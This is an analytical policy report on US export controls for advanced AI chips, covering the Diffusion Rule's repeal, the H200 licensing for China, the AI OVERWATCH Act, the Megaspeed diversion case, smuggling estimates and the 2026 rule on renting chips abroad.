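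Other details were more useful. The small-order exception exempted thousands of buyers who had too few chips to train a large model, and BIS did not have to judge their intentions. Vetting data centers was probably the most precise part of the rule, because it would have given officials information they otherwise lacked, such as who the customers were and whether the chips were still in place. It was also the most expensive part for companies, and a small operator in Kenya would have found FedRAMP High much harder to meet than Microsoft would.

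Much of this detail depended on the 10^26 threshold. BIS used it to decide which weights to control and which training allied buyers and validated end users could support with their chips. It also told American cloud companies to treat a customer outside the allied group as a warning sign if the customer wanted to train a model above the threshold. A validated operator, with its guards, audits and windowless server rooms, could therefore have rented chips to a Chinese internet company without military ties to train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations. This would have broken none of the conditions on training, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this much computation is enough for a leading model.

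How many errors of either kind the rule would have made is unknown, because the allocations never took effect in practice.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS promised a replacement. In the meantime, it issued guidance warning companies about diversion and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and stated that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

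Not everyone welcomed the decision. In *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, Chris MacKenzie quotes a statement that called the framework "an important step forward" in thinking about global access to advanced technology.

The announcement did not change the regulations, so the worldwide license requirement, the allocations and 4E091 stayed on the books for another 18 months while officials declined to apply them. During that time the Commerce Department had to deny reports that the rule was coming back, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes. Exporters could be fairly confident that nobody would punish them for ignoring the rule, but they could no longer rely on the three-year schedule meant to help them plan.

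The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its rule on renting chips abroad. It replaced the worldwide license requirement with one for five countries where it saw an unusually high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States could still ship to their own operations in those countries without a license if they reported certain information. The repeal also removed 4E091, the Commerce Control List's only code for model weights.

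## Licensing particular chips for China, 2025 and 2026

While the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced, the US government decided one product at a time which chips China could buy. It began with the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 performance limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China by requiring a license. In July it said that sales could resume, although neither the chip nor the published limits had changed since April.

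In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that, in return for the reversal, Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in China. This was a strange addition to a system meant to judge security risks, because the payment doesn't depend on how much risk the buyer poses. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the reversals as a departure from the long-standing US position that security controls were not negotiable.

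Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy H20s, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks they more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for better chips. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

This time the government wanted 25 percent of the revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It collects the money through an import duty, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on foreign-made advanced chips that pass through the United States on the way to foreign customers. Chips made in Taiwan would not normally take that route to China, but a new BIS rule gave companies a reason to use it by easing the licensing policy only for chips shipped to China from the United States.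 Critics have questioned whether the duty is legal.

### The rule of January 15, 2026

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, Federal Register, 2026) still requires exporters to get a license to sell an H200 to China. But if the chip is below two limits and the exporter meets a list of conditions, BIS now reviews the application case by case instead of presuming denial.

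The chip's TPP must be less than 21,000, and its "total DRAM bandwidth" must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit restricts memory speed, which the 2023 rule did not cover. The table compares three chips with these limits, using the speeds on the manufacturers' data sheets. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation Nvidia released after the H200.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review possible? |
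|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is only 0.4 percent below the TPP limit. BIS seems to have set the limit to fit chips the President had already agreed to sell, rather than by working out how much speed would be dangerous.

A published limit encourages chipmakers to design new chips just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. The B200 consists of two large dies, so a chip with only one of them would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, well below both limits. BIS therefore states in its summary of the rule that a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulatory text omits this requirement, but it caps volume, which discourages designing chips specially for China.

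The cap applies to each chip separately. An exporter has to show that the total computing power of a chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of what American customers have received of that chip, for use in the United States, since it went on sale. Nvidia could not use this policy to sell a chip made only for China, as the H800 was, because it would have to sell two in the United States for every one it sent to China. This is an improvement on the 2023 limits.

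The cap is also very high. Khawam reports that it would let China buy chips equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. By comparison, the Diffusion Rule allocated India the equivalent of about 50,000 over three years. H200s do AI arithmetic as fast as the H800s DeepSeek used. If each chip ran at the speed DeepSeek achieved, 900,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Nobody is likely to use them all in one training run, but several Chinese companies could each have enough to train a leading model.

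BIS wrote that it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A cap tied to American sales serves that purpose reasonably well, since American companies can also buy Blackwell chips. However, the cap does not distinguish between harmless and harmful Chinese buyers.

Two other conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. Congress had considered a similar requirement in the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve domestic customers first. The Senate passed it in 2025, but lawmakers dropped it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

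Before each shipment, an independent US-headquartered laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale. It picks a sample from the batch and confirms that processing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links to other chips are no higher than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. This is the easiest condition to enforce because the laboratory can examine the chip directly. But testing cannot establish who will use an H200 in China, which is the main worry.

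The conditions on customers try to. The exporter must confirm that:

- the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- no company on the Entity List is involved;
- none of these users will get remote access to the chips.

The exporter must also describe to BIS how the Chinese buyer screens its customers and guards its building. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must list any remote customers located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

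A buyer that rents out chips must also agree not to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS permits it. Read literally, this condition would require a Chinese cloud company to get BIS's permission before publishing an open-weight model it had trained on H200s. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict open-weight models.

BIS expected the change to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That works out to about 17 minutes per application, even though each one has to cover factory capacity in Taiwan and security guards in Hangzhou.

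The easier policy covers only customers located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still presumes denial, even though American officials could probably inspect a data center in Malaysia more easily than one in China. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to sell chips to China than as a way to sort buyers by risk.

### Licenses but few sales

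The Chinese government hesitated again after the December announcement. It held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, according to Khawam. By early March 2026 it had given some of them conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips. American licensing terms also delayed shipments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" those terms.

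The United States granted licenses for the H200 in May. In September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported Nvidia's position that the licenses had attracted little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of the company's data center revenue in the second quarter. Chinese companies had earlier expressed demand for millions of chips, worth tens of billions of dollars.

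Some analysts had expected the hesitation to pass. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called China's refusal to allow imports "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought China was trying to get the best foreign chip available while it built up its own industry. The second-quarter figure fits Kourabi's explanation somewhat better, but one quarter that began before the licenses arrived is not enough evidence to decide between them. The H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip, and some Blackwell chips were reaching China through third countries despite the controls.

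### Dependence or computing power

David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser when the January rule came out, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. On this view, strict controls had driven customers to Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, and cost American companies revenue. Selling chips to China would win those customers back and preserve American leverage over them.

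This works only if an H200 sold in China replaces a Chinese chip, which it probably would not do for now. Chinese factories cannot make as many advanced chips as Chinese developers want, so Huawei can sell nearly everything it produces, and an imported H200 mostly adds to the total. If Chinese companies bought all 900,000 chips on top of domestic production, they would gain about three times as much new computing power as they would from domestic production alone. Sacks has a better case over a longer period, because software written for Nvidia's chips makes it harder to switch, and Huawei would have less money to invest if it lost customers. But Beijing can limit both effects by requiring companies to buy local chips, and it has reportedly done so.

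American chips give Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply, but a buyer that expects a cutoff has good reason to find another supplier. Chinese companies experienced such a cutoff with the H20. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently.

Critics of the sales think computing power is what China lacks most. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese researchers agree that chips are short. Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at no more than 20 percent, mainly because of the shortage.

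Others object that nobody can enforce the rule's conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. The most likely buyers also have documented ties to the Chinese military, and the Defense Department lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". Nvidia says that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Even if that is true, the military could still use them through somebody else's data center. American inspectors had the same difficulty with computers in the 1990s.

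McGuire concluded that no policy on selling AI chips to China can be both permissive and enforceable while protecting US security, and that the United States should sell China none. That conclusion goes too far if it covers small numbers of slow chips, which would add little to what Chinese companies already have. The argument is strong for hundreds of thousands of H200s, because even a careful description of a customer's screening procedures does not show what the customer actually does.

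Companies on both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia profits from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

The objection about bargaining applies even though sales have been low. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump in September 2026 of being the first president to negotiate away export controls to China. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had the most rigorous export control regime in modern history, and that Democrats had done nothing while technology flowed abroad under Biden. The Biden administration did leave the H20 uncontrolled, but it did not ask for a share of the proceeds. Once the government has sold permission for one chip, Chinese officials have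 reason to refuse that chip and ask for the next, and American allies have less reason to forgo their own sales for the sake of security.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill in December 2025 to give Congress a say in these decisions. It would cover any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Mast modeled the bill on the law under which Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026.

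Senators from both parties introduced their own version on April 30. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data center chips into two groups. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every license to send the more advanced group to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to companies headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there. This group includes chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The B200 is well over the 21,000 TPP limit, while the H200 is below both that limit and the density limit, with a density of 19.4.

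To stop companies from designing chips around its limits, the bill would also ban any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that exceeds the much lower limits of 2023. This would ban a new chip equivalent to half a B200, but not a new copy of the H20, which would fall into the less advanced group because of its memory bandwidth.

For chips in that group, which includes the H200, Commerce would have to send Congress the license application at least 30 days before approving it. The department would also have to state the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the buyer does not and will not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations. Commerce could hardly certify this about Tencent while the Defense Department lists it as a military company.

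In the House version, Congress could use the 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution. The President could veto the resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam argues that review of arms sales works mainly through private consultation beforehand, when officials can drop a sale that Congress dislikes. That depends on some good will between Congress and the executive branch, which is scarce here. Sacks has publicly agreed with a description of the bill as an attack on presidential authority.

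The Senate version would also cancel existing licenses and require Commerce to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The strategy would have to consider the central factual claim in Sacks's argument, that China would do less to develop its own chips if it could buy American ones. Commerce could not change the technical limits for 24 months after the administration submitted the strategy.

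Fixed limits would prevent hurried increases like those that weakened computer controls around 2000, but they could also keep a ban in place after it had stopped making sense. Khawam would prefer congressional review even for the most advanced chips, because a review process can adapt to new technology while a ban tends to last through inertia. The case for a ban is that a president determined to sell could ignore the reviewers. That seems a more pressing danger here than an outdated ban, since the administration changed its policy on the H20 twice in four months.

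The bill's supporters attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, secured its place in the Senate's version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its version of the defense bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate's version then stalled until after the November elections.

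In early December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether Nvidia had knowingly helped chips reach China illegally. The hearing increased support in both parties for tighter controls (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). House leaders included the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final text of the defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, and a measure on chipmaking equipment.

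The version of the bill that the House committee approved in January barred Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The December text shortens the ban to at least 18 months and gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A House Republican released that text on December 8, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it the same week. As of December 9 Congress had not passed the bill, but The Business Times expected it to do so within days.

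## Finding out who the user is

An exporter can read a chip's speed off a data sheet, and the figure is the same for every buyer. Identifying the buyer takes more work, and the answer can change after the sale. A company can set up a subsidiary in another country within days, or be taken over by an owner the seller has never heard of.

The 2023 chip rule tried to deal with this by requiring a license for any buyer that has its headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of owners) does. Since the requirement took effect on November 17, 2023, a Chinese internet company has needed a license even to have controlled chips sent to its office in Kuala Lumpur. The rule is easy to apply when the subsidiary carries its parent's name, but much harder when nobody outside the company knows who the parent is.

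### A year of doubt

The requirement began as an end-user control, but in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the fastest chips into its worldwide license requirement. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and for a year exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied to those chips. If it didn't, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, because chip exports to Malaysia had not needed one before 2025.

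On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

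BIS settled the question on May 31. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the headquarters requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule and so had remained in force throughout. BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement only for buyers without a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau.

The guidance was less strict about chips that had already arrived. "Bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using, storing and servicing those chips "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide operator". It gave sellers no such reassurance and referred them to the procedure for disclosing their own violations.

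Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed source in the chip supply chain estimated the number to be in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and many Nvidia chips reach their users through server makers and resellers.

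Chris McGuire, the former official who opposed the H200 sales, argued that the guidance left another gap because foundries no longer had to take special care that the chips they made were not going to Chinese shell companies. BIS partly addressed this in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it narrowed the ways a foundry can clear a chip whose designer BIS has not approved.

### Megaspeed

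Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell who owns a customer. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) traces its history through business filings. The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. That November, the month the headquarters requirement took effect, it became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Late that year Alice Huang, who controlled the company, transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, a firm registered in Singapore.

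A seller that looked up Megaspeed's parent in 2024 would therefore have found another Singapore company. The Singapore police later concluded that Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role there, and gave her a stern warning. Huang is a Hong Kong resident, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. But the headquarters requirement depends on where a parent company is based, and a person who lives in Hong Kong can own a business run from Singapore.

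The financing makes it even harder to tell who is in control. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. In return, Apex received a claim on some of their assets. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024, reportedly pledged its entire business. The same person said such prepayments were common in the industry, and US rules at the time generally let Chinese customers rent chips abroad. But a customer that pays for the equipment in advance and can claim it if the deal fails has much of an owner's position without appearing as the parent company.

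US officials suspect that Megaspeed also helped chips physically reach China. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, the Department of Commerce (2026) says its investigation began in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation.

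Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion at the same average price. They may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit.

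The most specific accusation came on December 8, 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao. Shao is a Chinese executive who allegedly used his companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao joins two earlier defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager there.

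According to prosecutors, as reported in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), the defendants bought servers through a pass-through company so that Super Micro's records showed a harmless customer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to count in place of machines already in China, and that Liaw pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to hurry their review of suspicious orders. The original charges, brought in March, concerned $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia technology. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang and Shao are fugitives, and a broker in the scheme pleaded guilty in October.

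Neither Megaspeed nor its former chief executive faces charges. The company says its business is lawful. It also says it is investigating whether it complied with the controls, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). China denies that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get around the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but promised to look again. No court has yet ruled on who controlled the company or where the missing chips are.

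Singapore and the United States also investigated Megaspeed for months without sharing what they knew. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, dates the Singapore inquiry to February 2025 and says the government first learned of American interest in the company on June 24, the day of the BIS visit. The police could not tell from Singapore's own records whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone on to somewhere else. They asked Super Micro for information, then asked the US authorities several times for help, and received little from either. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence against Huang over the declarations. Their investigation of the company continues.

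### Names on a list

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related firms to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any took place. Sellers now need a license to send these firms anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

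A listing can be very precise, because officials can name a single company without restricting those around it. But the process is slow, and a listing applies by name. Megaspeed was listed about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The rule gives 7Road International as an alias, so the company could not avoid the listing by going back to its old name. A new firm with new directors, however, would not be covered until officials identified and listed it.

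Subsidiaries are a related weakness. A listing does not automatically cover separate companies that the listed one owns, so officials had to name Megaspeed's Malaysian and Thai firms one by one. Megaspeed's Australian subsidiary is not among the seven.

BIS had written the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, to deal with this. It extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed companies. It would cover the Australian subsidiary if Megaspeed owns at least half of it. The rule is narrower than a ban on a whole country but much broader than a list of names, since one listing can cover dozens of firms. It also shifts much of the research from officials to exporters, who would have to find out who owns each customer.

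The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, and has now extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade talks with China. China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of December 9, 2026, a half-owned subsidiary of a listed company is therefore restricted only if it is listed itself or another rule applies.

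Even in force, a 50 percent threshold would encourage companies to restructure their ownership to avoid it, just as chip limits led Nvidia to redesign its chips. A listed company that owns 50 percent of a Malaysian firm could sell a 1 percent stake to a friendly investor and fall below the threshold while still controlling the firm. The legal work would cost far less than redesigning the H100 did.

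### How many chips got through

Researchers can only estimate how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The most thorough recent attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit weights each chip by its speed, as the Diffusion Rule's allocations did. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and nearly three-quarters of what the H200 rule of January 2026 would let China buy legally.

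Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected schemes. Its median guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diversion is detected. This gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles, and gives about 700,000.

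Earlier estimates were lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) drew partly on three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. Aqib Zakaria later extended the CNAS figure through 2025 for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
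| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took its gray-market model largely from CNAS. An error in CNAS's original count of sellers would affect all three.

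Epoch's diversion figure also depends heavily on two cases. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch treated the cases as separate because Megaspeed reportedly had other suppliers, and it allowed for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips went to China. The December indictment now alleges that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed, so the alleged total may count some chips twice.

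Defendants have admitted to much less smuggling. A plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global describes 1,776 H100-equivalents believed to have reached China. I trust the lower half of Epoch's range more than the upper half, which assumes a great deal of smuggling that has left no trace. But even 290,000 is far too many for individual travelers to have carried in their luggage, which implies organized buying through companies.

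These estimates count only hardware that entered China, so they exclude chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought and kept abroad. If Reuters's source is right, the gap in the headquarters requirement may have given Chinese companies a comparable amount of computing power in a single year.

### Who does the checking

BIS relies on export control officers, stationed at American embassies and consulates, to visit foreign buyers. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts, including two in Beijing and one each in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taipei. The officer in Singapore also covers other countries. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS's top enforcement official said the bureau had nobody in South America and sometimes flew agents to Brazil.

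The number of officers abroad is growing. For fiscal year 2026, BIS (2025) asked Congress for $303 million and 830 positions in all, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the money would bring the number of officers abroad to 30 (Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025)). The request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number from 25 to more than 65 and add 290 special agents, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*. The 25 presumably includes posts created since BIS wrote its list, or posts it has not yet filled.

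Sixty-five officers could visit many more data centers than eleven could, but they would see only what is there on the day of the visit. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee about smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection. An officer who relied on the labels would miss this. Singapore also describes the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed as voluntary.

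Most of the checking falls to sellers. The law blog CM Trade Law (2026) advises chip exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* goes further and calls for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' duty to identify the people behind an account. Without one, it argues, the government cannot know how China is getting around the existing rules.

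A seller loses money whenever it turns a customer away, so it can't be relied on to investigate its customers. If the charges are true, a co-founder of Super Micro was working against the company's own compliance staff. The penalties for carelessness would have to outweigh an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Banks have checked their customers for decades and still launder money, though the checks make laundering slower and more expensive.

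A rule based on identity can fail even where company records are accurate, though smugglers can also choose to register in less careful countries. Singapore keeps a proper company register, and between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud in server purchases. Its police can pursue a false statement to a supplier but not the export of a chip to China, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The company register correctly recorded Swiftdata as Megaspeed's owner, but a seller could learn very little from that about who was paying for the chips or where they would end up.

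Better checks would have to use evidence that is harder to fake than a registration, and large orders leave plenty of it. Fifty thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips draw about 50 megawatts before cooling, so a real buyer has a power contract and a building large enough to run them. According to prosecutors, the pass-through company in the Super Micro case could not have stored or used the servers it was buying. A check of its electricity supply would have given good reason to stop the sale.

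This would work less well for small buyers. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China, many with only a few dozen to sell. No seller can audit the power supply of every customer who wants eight chips. This weakness would be tolerable if checks on large buyers forced smugglers to split their orders into hundreds of small ones, since that would slow them down and give investigators more chances to catch them.

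Customer checks can solve much of the problem of identifying users, but only if someone repeats them after delivery, and BIS does not yet have the staff for that. Because so little was known about buyers, BIS resorted to restricting by country in November 2026, requiring licenses for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

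## Renting chips abroad: the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not buy. It would have needed a license to have a thousand H100s delivered to its own office in Kuala Lumpur, and BIS would probably have refused. But a Malaysian company could install the same chips in its own building and rent them to the Chinese company over the internet. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex reportedly rented computing power this way, paying Megaspeed in advance.

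### Why renting did not count as exporting

The gap came from BIS's own reading of the law. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that foreigners' remote use of software on American servers was not an export, as long as they could not download the software and did not receive code, a license key or controlled technology. A 2011 opinion added that a cloud provider is not the exporter of the data its customers store, so it did not need deemed export licenses for foreign technicians who maintained the system.

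These opinions followed from the idea that exporting an item means sending it, and a rented chip stays where it is. That distinction did little harm when cloud companies mostly rented out ordinary servers, but it became a serious weakness once the United States wanted to deny China the chips themselves.

In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government license remote access under the 2018 export control act. Lawler told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to the cloud and that this gives China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The 2018 act refers to exports, reexports and transfers, and BIS had held for years that renting was none of these, so the bill's supporters thought BIS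 needed new authority. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS acted.

The new BIS rule regulates rentals indirectly. It requires a license to ship the chip, depending on what the data center will do with the chip, but does not define the rental itself as an export. The 1996 computer rule took the same approach when it barred nationals of embargoed countries from using an exported machine "computationally".

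A chip installed in Virginia is never exported, so a Chinese company that rents it does not appear to trigger the new requirement. Lawler's bill could cover that case.

### What section 744.24 requires

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and its main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data center can be in any country, including Norway or Malaysia. Indirect access also counts, so the rule still applies if the operator rents its chips to a reseller in Singapore that serves customers in Beijing.

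Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. They could therefore infer it if a server maker sold 10,000 chips to a new data center and took care never to ask about its customers. But if the data center's operator lies convincingly, only the operator has broken this rule.

A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, this threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning sites connected closely enough to divide up work and copy data among themselves as if they were one. Without this provision, an operator could have avoided the threshold by splitting one large data center into several small ones nearby. The control covers chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The usual exemption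 for foreign-made goods with little American content does not apply, so assembling a server in Taiwan does not exempt it.

The license requirement also continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Thailand buys chips to serve Thai banks and two years later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer. Whoever makes that change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a license first, even if they had no part in the original sale. The change of use legally counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same place.

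Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

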